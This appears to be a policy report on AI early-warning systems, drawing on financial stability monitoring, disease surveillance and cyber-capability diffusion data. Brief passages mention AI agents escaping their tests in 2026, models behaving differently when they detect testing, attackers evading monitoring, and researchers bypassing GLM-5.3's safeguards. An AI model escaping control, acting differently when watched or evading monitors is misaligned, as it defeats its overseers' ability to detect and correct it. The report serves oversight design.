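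Whether the American alarm of 2001 to 2003 was false depends on which of these tests one applies. Edge and Meisenzahl count it as false because the final gap was unremarkable, but a severe banking crisis began in 2007. A supervisor who had demanded more capital in 2003 would have been four years early, but might well have been glad of the extra capital when the crisis came. The gap's defenders seem more persuasive about buffers, which remain useful for years, than they would be about measures that must be well timed. The gap is also harder to interpret in emerging economies, where rapid lending may only mean that more people are getting access to banks.

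### Weak points, triggers and stress tests

Supervisors deal with the timing problem partly by separating vulnerabilities from triggers. A vulnerability is a weakness that usually builds slowly, such as a bank's reliance on deposits that customers can withdraw at once. A trigger is a sudden event that exposes the weakness, such as a large bankruptcy or a pandemic. Supervisors can measure many vulnerabilities but can rarely predict triggers. The Federal Reserve organizes its financial stability reports around this distinction and tracks four vulnerabilities: high asset prices, heavy borrowing by households and businesses, too much debt within the financial sector, and funding that can be withdrawn quickly.

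Officials now talk about the AI boom in these terms. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported its chair's concern that increased borrowing to buy bonds and shares, together with high prices and optimism about AI, could amplify a future fall in the markets. *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the board also warned in November about the growing debt behind AI investment, which companies might struggle to repay if AI earns less than they expect. The warnings don't include a date or a likely trigger. They concern the money behind AI, and would be much the same if the models had no dangerous capabilities.

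A stress test checks whether banks could survive a severe shock, and the result is useful even if nobody expects that shock to happen. Supervisors invent a severe but plausible scenario, estimate each bank's losses quarter by quarter, and check whether its capital stays above the required minimum. The Federal Reserve's 2025 test assumed a recession in which unemployment rose to 10 percent and house prices fell by a third. It estimated that the 22 banks tested would lose about $550 billion in total and that all would stay above the minimum.

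The weakness of a stress test is that supervisors have to think of the right scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve had not yet included the bank in its tests, and the main scenario it had published a month earlier assumed interest rates would fall.

### AI has no comparable record

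Kaminsky and colleagues could calibrate their thresholds on 76 crises. For AI catastrophes, the "crisis followed" column of the table would be empty. Analysts could still estimate an AI indicator's false alarm rate by counting how often it goes off in calm periods. But they could not calculate its noise-to-signal ratio, because the share of crises with an alarm would be zero divided by zero. Judged on false alarms alone, an indicator that had never gone off would look perfect even if it was broken.

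One way around this is to calibrate indicators on smaller harms, such as computer break-ins in which attackers used AI. There are enough of these to test an indicator, and one that failed to predict them would be hard to trust for larger harms. But an indicator that predicts small attacks might not predict a catastrophe. Moderately skilled criminals using widely available tools carry out many of the small break-ins, whereas a single group with a much better model could cause a catastrophe.

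Data from more countries would help less with AI than it did in finance. Currency crises in Chile and Finland are partly separate events, so each provides some new evidence. Leading AI models become available in many countries at about the same time, so if one caused serious harm in ten countries at once, that would be closer to one observation than to ten.

The technology also changes too fast for a method that needs a long, stable history. Basel's trend assumes credit cycles of about 30 years, while many AI benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that, in the eleven months since its previous report on AI, cheaper open-weight models and models that work through problems in several steps had appeared, and large technology companies had extended their control over the supply chain. An analyst who saw benchmark scores jump above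 their trend would face an acute form of the problem that Edge and Meisenzahl identified. The analyst couldn't immediately tell whether the jump was a brief deviation or the start of a new trend, and by the time there was enough data to tell, developers might have replaced the model several times.

A threshold for AI therefore has to rest mainly on an argument about how harm would happen, rather than on the frequency of past disasters. Experts might reason that a model that can carry out every step of an attack on a power company without help is dangerous, regardless of the historical record. Such a threshold may be sensible, but nobody can calculate its error rate as economists can for thresholds that predict currency crises.

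### How financial authorities monitor AI

Authorities can measure vulnerabilities without a record of past catastrophes, and financial authorities have started doing this for AI in their own sector. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 responses to a survey of the board's members, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. A large majority collected data on how financial firms use AI, most often by surveying the firms, but far fewer could measure the dangers this use might create.

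The report distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a vulnerability itself, from proxy indicators, which give indirect evidence of it. For adoption, a direct indicator might be an inventory of what each bank uses AI for, and a proxy might be the number of AI patents that banks apply for. The board suggests a long list of indicators for specific vulnerabilities, including these:

| Vulnerability | Suggested indicator | What makes it hard to monitor |
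|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few AI suppliers | Critical AI services that rely on a single provider | Little evidence that authorities examine in depth how easily firms could switch |
| AI systems making markets move together | Institutions using the same pre-trained model | No direct indicators or stress-test results exist |
| Cyberattacks | AI-related attacks on the financial sector | General incident reports may not show AI's role |
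| Poorly understood or badly governed models | Problems that supervisors find with firms' AI models | Supervisors mostly assess one institution at a time |

Authorities monitor dependence on suppliers better than other vulnerabilities, partly because they already had rules on outsourcing. In British surveys, outside suppliers accounted for 33 percent of the financial sector's uses of AI in 2024, up from 17 percent in 2022. The three most common model providers made up 44 percent of those that firms named, up from 18 percent. Supervisors can recognize that a failure at one of these providers would now affect more firms, even without having seen an AI crisis. But the firms rated only about 16 percent of the uses from outside suppliers as highly material, so the immediate danger may be smaller than the rise suggests.

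Market correlations are much harder to measure. If many funds use the same model, they might all sell the same shares at once. The board found little evidence so far that this has affected markets, but few authorities collect data that would show it. One method it mentions is studying AI service outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume and in the variability of share returns, which suggests that a noticeable number of investors had come to rely on it.

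The data gaps arise partly because authorities collect monitoring data infrequently. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often, although AI can change a lot in a year. Firms also use different definitions. Some report a model they bought and then modified as the supplier's, while others report it as their own, so the indicator of dependence on suppliers can change even when dependence doesn't. Most of the reporting is voluntary, and the firms that choose to answer may not be typical. Authorities also struggle to reach AI developers, many of which fall outside financial regulation.

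The board had the most difficulty with misaligned AI systems, whose goals or decisions diverge from what their developers or users intended. It called them a vulnerability but could not identify specific indicators, and suggested only that authorities look at firms' lists of models and how they manage the risks. This is also the vulnerability closest to the agents that escaped from their tests in 2026. Financial supervisors still lack such indicators despite their long experience, legal powers and regular contact with the firms they oversee, so a new AI agency should probably not expect to find them quickly.

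The board's later work focuses more on what firms should do. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, concludes that AI adoption appears to have accelerated since 2024 and offers firms 12 voluntary practices. The Bank of Japan announced the final version in October. By then the most capable models were themselves a concern. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers in August that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate worry for the global financial system. He also said that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to Seers, reporting for Reuters.

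### Stress tests and buffers for AI

A government could test its defences against AI much as supervisors test banks. Suppose a model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software became free to download next Monday. A health ministry could work out how many hospitals run the software, how soon the supplier could repair it, and how many days the hospitals could treat patients without their computers. The ministry could do this without knowing when such a model will appear.

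Financial firms have begun to do something similar. One of the board's 12 practices is for firms to include AI-related cyberattacks in their tests and exercises, and Bailey has asked firms to make sure that they and their most important suppliers can recover from an attack. The results will be less precise than estimates of banks' mortgage losses, which supervisors can base on earlier recessions. Cyberattacks that did not involve AI offer some guidance. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England and showed how one unrepaired flaw could affect many hospitals at once. But an AI agent that changed its methods during an attack might do damage that planners would not expect from earlier cases.

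Capital buffers are also a useful model, provided governments build them before an alarm. A buffer against AI-assisted attacks could consist of offline backups, spare equipment and engineers free to repair software in an emergency. Banks normally get a year to raise their capital. If the diffusion lag is shorter than that, a government that waits for the alarm will start too late.

Some bank supervisors have already moved towards permanent buffers. In December 2019 the Bank of England decided to aim for a countercyclical buffer of about 2 percent in ordinary times, twice the previous level, rather than wait for signs of a boom. The buffer was still at 1 percent when the pandemic arrived, but the Bank could cut it to zero at once in March 2020, which let banks keep lending. The buffer helped even though no credit indicator had predicted the pandemic. A permanent reserve against AI attacks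 would cost money even in years without an attack, but hospitals could also use the backups after an ordinary ransomware attack or a flood.

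## How does disease surveillance find outbreaks in incomplete data?

Central banks look for weaknesses that build up over years, but a health agency may have only days to notice an outbreak. It also never hears about most infections, because people with flu often stay at home and doctors don't test everyone they see. When doctors do test, laboratories send in the results late. Agencies cope by combining fast but unreliable sources of data with slower, more accurate ones.

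### What counts as a case

An agency cannot count cases until it has a case definition, the criteria for who counts as having the disease. American clinics that monitor flu-like illness count patients with a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) and a cough or sore throat. This definition includes many people who don't have flu, but a doctor can apply it without a test. For serious diseases, agencies often grade cases by how strong the evidence is. A suspected case has the right symptoms, a probable case also has other evidence, such as contact with a known patient, and a confirmed case has a positive laboratory test. Similar grades would let an agency monitoring AI record an event before anyone had worked out what part the AI system played in it.

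Some diseases are notifiable, meaning doctors or laboratories must report them by law. The reports are still incomplete, because a case is reported only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor orders the right test. In England, laboratories must report positive norovirus tests, but *An application of nowcasting methods*, a study of the winter of 2023 to 2024, notes that the national database contains too many results from hospitals and care homes to be typical of the population.

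### From news reports to laboratory tests

Surveillance systems use several layers of data, listed here roughly from the fastest to the most reliable:

| Source | Usual delay | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and rumours | Hours | Events that official systems have missed | Most reports lead nowhere |
| Symptoms recorded in hospitals | About a day | Unusual patterns before any diagnosis | Many diseases start with the same symptoms |
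| Wastewater | Several days | Infections in people who never see a doctor | Can't identify who is ill |
| Sentinel clinics | One to two weeks | A trend that is comparable from year to year | Too few clinics to catch small outbreaks |
| Notifiable disease reports | Days to weeks | Individual patients whose contacts officials can trace | Doctors have to recognize the disease |
| Laboratory confirmation | Hours to weeks | The cause | A test finds only what it was designed to find |

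The World Health Organization (WHO) scans news and online reports around the clock. PAHO (2023), its office for the Americas, reports that in an average month this scanning found about 1,000 relevant signals, of which staff highlighted 40 for the emergency programme. Staff identified 35 new events and completed five rapid risk assessments. Scanning takes little effort, but somebody has to read and check the results. Scanning can also be very fast. On December 30, 2019, ProMED, a mailing list on which health workers share news of outbreaks, carried a message about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan.

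Syndromic surveillance tracks symptoms rather than diagnoses. Emergency departments automatically send a short record of each visit, so officials may see a rise in vomiting in one district several days before a laboratory identifies norovirus.

Wastewater testing can detect infections in people who don't feel ill. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, but they shed the virus into the sewers. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found related polioviruses in London's sewage, and the government offered every child in the city aged one to nine an extra vaccine dose, although no one there had been paralysed.

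Sentinel clinics are a fixed group of clinics that report every week how many patients they saw for any reason and how many of those had flu-like illness. An agency uses these counts to calculate the share of patients with flu-like illness, so a busy week at the clinics doesn't look like an epidemic.

### The Ebola test that came back negative

Laboratory results are usually the most reliable evidence, but in 2026 they misled officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first samples from patients in the eastern province of Ituri tested negative for Ebola on a GeneXpert machine on April 30, and more samples tested negative a couple of weeks later (Michigan Public, 2026). The patients did have Ebola, but it was caused by a rarer species, Bundibugyo virus. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that the test, the most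 widely used near patients in past outbreaks, detects only the species that caused most of those outbreaks.

Less precise evidence gave an earlier warning. On May 5, WHO heard of unexplained deaths in the town of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days, according to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. The national laboratory in Kinshasa then got a positive result from a test for the whole virus family, and genetic sequencing identified the species on May 14. By then the virus had been spreading undetected for several weeks. *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence* adds that existing systems had picked up surges in symptoms and infections among health workers between the alert and the confirmation. But those signals are easier to recognize in hindsight. In the weeks before the outbreak became official, the region had four other reports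 of suspected haemorrhagic fever, all with negative tests, and it is unclear whether they were related to the outbreak.

A negative result should have reassured officials only about the species the test could detect. Safety tests for AI models have the same limit. A cluster of strange events should therefore trigger a broader investigation even when the standard test finds nothing.

### When is a count unusually high?

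For common illnesses, agencies need a rule that separates an outbreak from ordinary variation. Suppose a hospital has recently seen an average of 10 patients a day with severe diarrhoea. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies around its average, is 3. A common rule raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average:

threshold = 10 + 3 × 3 = 19

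The alarm would go off at 20 patients but not at 18. If the counts followed a bell curve, an ordinary day would exceed the threshold about once in 740 days. That is rare for one hospital, but a national system that tracks ten groups of symptoms at 500 hospitals would make 5,000 such comparisons a day and raise about seven false alarms. Real counts tend to have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the true number would probably be higher.

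The agency could instead raise the alarm at two standard deviations, which is 16 patients. If an outbreak added six patients a day, the count would exceed 16 on about half of all days but 19 on only about one day in six. The lower threshold would catch the outbreak much sooner, but each series would have a false alarm about every six weeks. Agencies usually respond to these alarms by telephoning the hospital, so most false alarms do little harm. Acting on one without checking can do far more harm, as when the United States vaccinated millions of people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

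If the baseline includes the last few days, a slowly growing outbreak raises the average and becomes harder to detect. Many systems therefore leave a gap of two days between the baseline and the day they are testing. They may also compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks, because fewer people see a doctor at weekends.

An AI company could apply the same rule to the number of requests for attack code that it blocks each day. But it would need to divide by the total number of requests, or an advertising campaign that brought in many new users would set off the alarm. It would also need a new baseline whenever it released a new model.

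### Correcting for late reports

The latest figures in a disease database are nearly always too low, because some reports of recent cases haven't arrived yet. A growing epidemic can therefore appear to be shrinking. Reporting delays range from several days for flu and Ebola to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*, a paper on software that corrects for them.

Nowcasting estimates the current case count while reports are still arriving. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version based on a technique insurers use to estimate claims. It requires two dates for each case, one for the event (such as the start of symptoms) and one for the report. From past cases, the agency works out what share of reports usually arrives on the same day, a day later and so on. It then divides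 each recent count by the share that should have arrived by now.

Suppose 40 percent of reports arrive on the day itself, 30 percent a day later, 20 percent after two days and 10 percent after three. On Thursday evening the database might look like this:

| Day | Reports so far | Share expected by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 90% | 10 |
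| Wednesday | 7 | 70% | 10 |
| Thursday | 4 | 40% | 10 |

In the raw figures, cases appear to have fallen by more than half since Monday, but the estimates show no change. To find out how uncertain the estimates are, Johnson and colleagues repeat the calculation for past dates, using only the reports available at the time, and compare the results with the eventual counts. They tried the method on COVID-19 hospital admissions in Germany, where the figures sometimes took months to settle, and on norovirus in England. It improved on the uncorrected figures in every test.

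The simple version assumes that delays stay the same, but a large outbreak can change them by overwhelming laboratories. Confirmed Ebola cases in the Congo rose from 33 to 105 between the reports of May 18 and May 24, 2026, but WHO AFRO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) urged caution because of delays. *The cost of blind spots* explains that laboratories were working through a backlog of samples, so part of the rise came from old infections.

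An AI incident database that recorded both when each event happened and when its report arrived could use nowcasting to estimate how many reports of recent events are still to come. Without that estimate, the most recent months may look safer than they were. Nowcasting only corrects for late reports, so it can't recover an incident that a company never tells anyone about.

### When must a country tell the world?

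The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, set out when a government has to notify WHO of an event. Four diseases always require notification, even if there is only one case. UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005* lists them as smallpox, polio, human flu caused by a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
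2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Officials must always ask these questions about certain diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, and about any other event that might matter internationally, even if they don't know its cause. For example, four health workers dying within days is both serious and unusual, so officials could answer yes to two questions while the Ebola test was still negative.

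A government must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours and notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It also has 24 hours to give a first reply when WHO asks about a report from another source, such as a newspaper. These deadlines start only once a report has reached national officials, so they don't shorten the delay when a clinic takes three weeks to notice an outbreak.

Countries agreed on several changes in 2024, which took effect on September 19, 2025:

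- **Unknown lung diseases.** Officials now have to pay particular attention to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.
- **Polio.** Under the old wording in *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, only cases caused by wild poliovirus always required notification. The rule now also covers cases caused by viruses descended from the live vaccine.
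- **A higher alert.** WHO's director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing public health emergency of international concern. Countries rejected a proposal for a lower level, an "early action alert" for events that were not yet emergencies.

The changes took effect for 182 of 196 countries, according to allAfrica's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. Eleven countries, including the United States, had rejected them, though most were only waiting for parliamentary approval.

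The Ebola outbreak was an early test of the new levels. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* recounts that the director-general declared an international emergency on May 17, two days after the Congo declared the outbreak and two days before WHO's committee of outside experts first met. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* stated that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. WHO's formal system acted quickly once the laboratory had identified the virus. The response has been harder, and WHO (2026) was still updating its recommendations on November 27.

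The International Health Regulations don't impose penalties, and governments have reasons to stay quiet about an outbreak, because other countries may respond by closing borders or banning imports. WHO asked China about the pneumonia in Wuhan on January 1, 2020, and received information on January 3, later than the rules allow. To make governments less afraid to report, the regulations limit what WHO may pass on to other countries before an event becomes an international emergency or meets certain other conditions. If a government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows.

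The questions would need little change for AI. The third could be whether the same failure might occur in other companies' systems. The escape of OpenAI's agent in July 2026 would probably have qualified, since it was unusual and had already affected a second company. The two-out-of-four rule would also let officials act before they agreed on the cause, which may take much longer to establish for an AI agent than for a virus.

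### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu activity in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. Figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically arrived two weeks late, while search data were available almost immediately and cost very little to collect.

Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that matched best. With so many terms and so few data points, some were bound to match by chance. Searches about high school basketball rose and fell with flu because both peak in winter, so the engineers had to remove them by hand. The first version of Google Flu Trends partly detected winter rather than flu, and it completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season.

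The engineers revised the model that year, but its estimates then became too high instead of too low. Between August 2011 and September 2013, they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50 percent too high in the 2011 to 2012 flu season, and early in 2013 they reached more than double the CDC's figure.

Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the errors than alarming news coverage. The coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu that winter, but the errors lasted two years. In 2011 Google started suggesting related searches, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase searches about flu even if flu cases did not rise. Outsiders could not check this properly because Google never published the 45 search terms that the model used.

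The slow official data were better even for estimating current flu activity. A simple projection from old CDC figures missed the true share of doctor visits for flu-like illness by 0.31 percentage points on average, against 0.49 for Google. A model that used both and corrected itself as new CDC figures arrived missed by 0.23 points. Search data were therefore useful as an addition to clinic reports but not as a replacement. Later systems such as ARGO followed this approach and recalculated the weight of each search term every week.

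An AI agency may also be tempted to rely on automatic counts, because companies' filters can count suspicious conversations at little cost. If a company makes its filter stricter, the count will rise even if users' behavior hasn't changed. The agency could have people review a random sample of conversations every month and use the results to correct the count. This would be slower and more expensive, but without it nobody would know when the count was wrong.

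### Finding side effects without counting patients

Drug regulators have a data problem much like that of an AI incident database. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, so many go unreported, and the reports don't show how many people took each drug. Regulators therefore can't calculate how often a side effect occurs. Instead, they look for disproportionality, where one side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports.

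Suppose a database contains 200 reports about a new drug and 100,000 about all others:

| | Liver failure | Other side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 10 percent of reports about the new drug and 2 percent of reports about the other drugs. Dividing 10 by 2 gives a proportional reporting ratio of 5. A widely used rule treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three reports and a statistical test suggests that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

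The method works without the number of patients because that number cancels out. Let N be the number of people taking the drug, r the share who get liver failure, and p the chance that someone reports it. The database will contain about N × r × p reports of liver failure. If s and q are the corresponding figures for all other side effects, the share of reports about liver failure is:

Nrp / (Nrp + Nsq) = rp / (rp + sq)

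Doubling the number of patients doubles every count and leaves the share unchanged. But the reporting chances p and q cancel only if they are equal. If a newspaper links the drug to liver failure, doctors may report more of those cases, and the ratio will rise even if the drug is harmless.

The ratio can also be misleading. Suppose a scandal about an older drug brings in another 10,000 reports of liver failure. Liver failure would then make up about 11 percent of reports on all other drugs, and the new drug's ratio would fall from 5 to about 0.9. The signal would disappear even though nothing about the new drug had changed. A drug that made every side effect twice as common would also produce no signal, because each side effect's share of the drug's reports would stay the same. And if doctors mainly prescribe the drug to people with liver disease, the disease may explain the reports of liver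 failure.

Regulators treat a ratio of 5 as a reason to investigate, usually with medical records that show how many patients took the drug and what happened to them. The ratio doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely.

AI incident records could support the same calculation. If 10 percent of the reports about one coding agent concerned deleted files, against 2 percent for other agents, its developer would have good reason to investigate. The comparison wouldn't require knowing how many people used the agent. But it would miss an agent that was worse in every respect, so it can't replace usage data.

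### Where the comparison with AI fails

Many of these methods seem to fit AI monitoring because it, like disease surveillance, must deal with unknown exposure and patchy reporting. But the methods were designed for infections, and AI differs from an infection in several ways.

An infectious disease spreads from person to person, so today's cases help predict next week's. Officials can trace a patient's contacts and estimate how many people each patient infects. AI incidents, by contrast, mostly don't cause one another. Two hospitals may suffer similar failures because they bought the same product, and tracing contacts between them wouldn't help. A flawed update can reach millions of users on the same afternoon, leaving no slow early growth for an alarm rule to detect. Methods of misuse do spread between people, for instance when someone posts a way around a model's safeguards, but one post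 can reach thousands at once.

Pathogens also change slowly compared with AI. A measles test designed ten years ago still works, and years of past cases can provide a baseline. Flu changes enough that its vaccines need regular updates, but it is still recognizable as flu. Companies replace AI models too quickly for a baseline like this. Central banks' methods are hard to apply to AI for the same reason.

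No laboratory test can establish whether AI caused an event, the way a swab can establish that a patient has measles even if the doctor suspected something else. If a bank loses money after an employee follows a chatbot's advice, investigators may have the full conversation and still disagree about whether the chatbot, the employee or the bank's procedures were to blame. After a cyberattack, they may not know whether the attacker used AI. An agency monitoring AI could therefore have many suspected incidents but be able to confirm few of them.

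Finally, AI developers, attackers and some models can deliberately change their behavior in response to monitoring, which viruses can't do. Developers can train a model to do well on a known test, or avoid looking closely for incidents that they would have to report. Attackers can switch to a model that they run on their own computers, or divide a task into requests that look harmless. Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. People also react to disease surveillance, as when farmers hide sick animals or governments delay reporting outbreaks. But the virus keeps spreading and patients eventually show up in hospitals, whereas a skilled attacker may leave no comparable evidence.

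Wastewater monitoring is an especially attractive model because the people it covers don't have to report anything and have little reason to change their behaviour. The nearest equivalent for AI would be anonymous summaries of what people ask models to do, taken from all conversations rather than only those that someone complained about. However, AI companies control access to those conversations, and the summaries would miss open-weight models running on private computers.

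## Which signals would show a dangerous AI capability spreading before it does harm?

Usually only one company has a new AI capability for a while before many people can use it, which gives outsiders some time to notice it and prepare. The ability to attack software is the best example. In 2026 it spread from one restricted model to a freely downloadable one in about five months, and testers measured it several times during that period.

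To attack software, someone has to find a vulnerability (a flaw that could let them misuse a program) and then develop an exploit that turns the flaw into a working attack. A model can be much better at one of these skills than the other, so officials need to know which one a test measures.

### From a laboratory result to an attack

A capability like this tends to pass through eight stages, though they can overlap:

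| Stage | Signal | Who has the signal | Warning before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal result | Scores of unreleased models | The developer | Longest, but outsiders can't see it |
| Outside test | Scores on the same tasks as earlier models | Government institutes and testing firms | Several months, if the test comes before release |
| Release with safeguards | Published scores and customers' findings | The public, though only the developer sees how people use the model | Roughly four to seven months until a free equivalent appears |
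| Match by an open-weight model | Scores of the best downloadable model | Anyone who runs the tests | As long as attackers take to adopt it |
| Falling cost | Price per task and hardware needed | Anyone | Uncertain, but shorter |
| Ready-made tools | Packages that unskilled people can use | Security firms and police | Probably very little |
| Misuse attempts | Refused requests and closed accounts | Developers of closed models | Little or none |
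| Harm | Break-ins and ransom demands | Victims, insurers and police | None |

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The paper is by employees of Anthropic, the US company that developed the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

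Outsiders had trouble judging Mythos Preview even after the announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a group that tracks AI progress, explains that some published scores came from an early internal version, which was about as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. People who said that Mythos Preview was nothing special were often right about the version whose scores they had seen. A government that tests a model before release could also underestimate it if the developer keeps training it after the test.

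After the release of Mythos Preview, the public count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of the model, so the organizations may have searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and reported four false positives. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. A count of vulnerabilities, like a count of incidents, is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into finding them.

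Open-weight models came next. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release for download. In one test, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In another test, on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best closed models achieved for 20 flaws on average.

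Another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It considered the model so good at exploiting security flaws that it delayed the download by two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison. But GLM-5.3 also did well in tests by Irregular, a firm with no model of its own to sell. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

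Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far as Opus, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

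The signals become less reliable in the last stages. Once a good open-weight model is available, a fall in the attack requests that companies refuse could mean attackers have moved to a model no one monitors.

### Measuring the diffusion lag

Analysts usually estimate the diffusion lag, the delay before a leading model's capability becomes widely available, from release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, takes an open model's release date, D, and the earliest date, T, on which any closed model had scored at least as well:

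lag = D − T

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on February 5. The lag is 131 days, or 4.3 months. Other tests of GLM-5.2 give different answers:

| Test | Closed model with a similar score | Release of closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 3.4 months |
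| Cyber skills (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 4.3 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 6.1 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 6.7 months |

Some of this variation comes from the skills involved. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 across 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks, which also require a model to keep following a plan. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. The shorter lag is probably the better guide to when skilled criminals will get useful help, and the longer one to when a model could carry out most of an attack alone.

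The lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. In spring 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks that included private ones and found a lag of about eight months, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months.

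CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 had 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so on a task where the DeepSeek model had a 50 percent chance, Opus would succeed about 75 percent of the time. The leading US model closest in score to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

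A single scale makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, but one number can hide large differences between skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a set of difficult science questions, close to Opus 4.6's 91 percent, but it scored 44 percent to Opus 4.6's 60 percent on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

It is unclear whether open-weight models' lag is getting shorter. AISI's estimate for cyber skills fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. For general ability, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's latest figure for cyber skills, from October 2026. The groups use different tests, so a difference of a month or two between their estimates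 is probably too small to be meaningful.

Epoch and Anthropic also seem to disagree about GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues put its ability to build exploits in the same class as Mythos Preview's, which Anthropic had released to partners less than five months before GLM-5.3 was due for download. Epoch's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. They probably differ because Anthropic looked at one dangerous ability, while Epoch combined scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's approach may be more useful for a warning system, since an attacker needs one working exploit rather than a high average. But Epoch's index depends less on the judgment of a company that sells AI models.

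### Using the time before wide access

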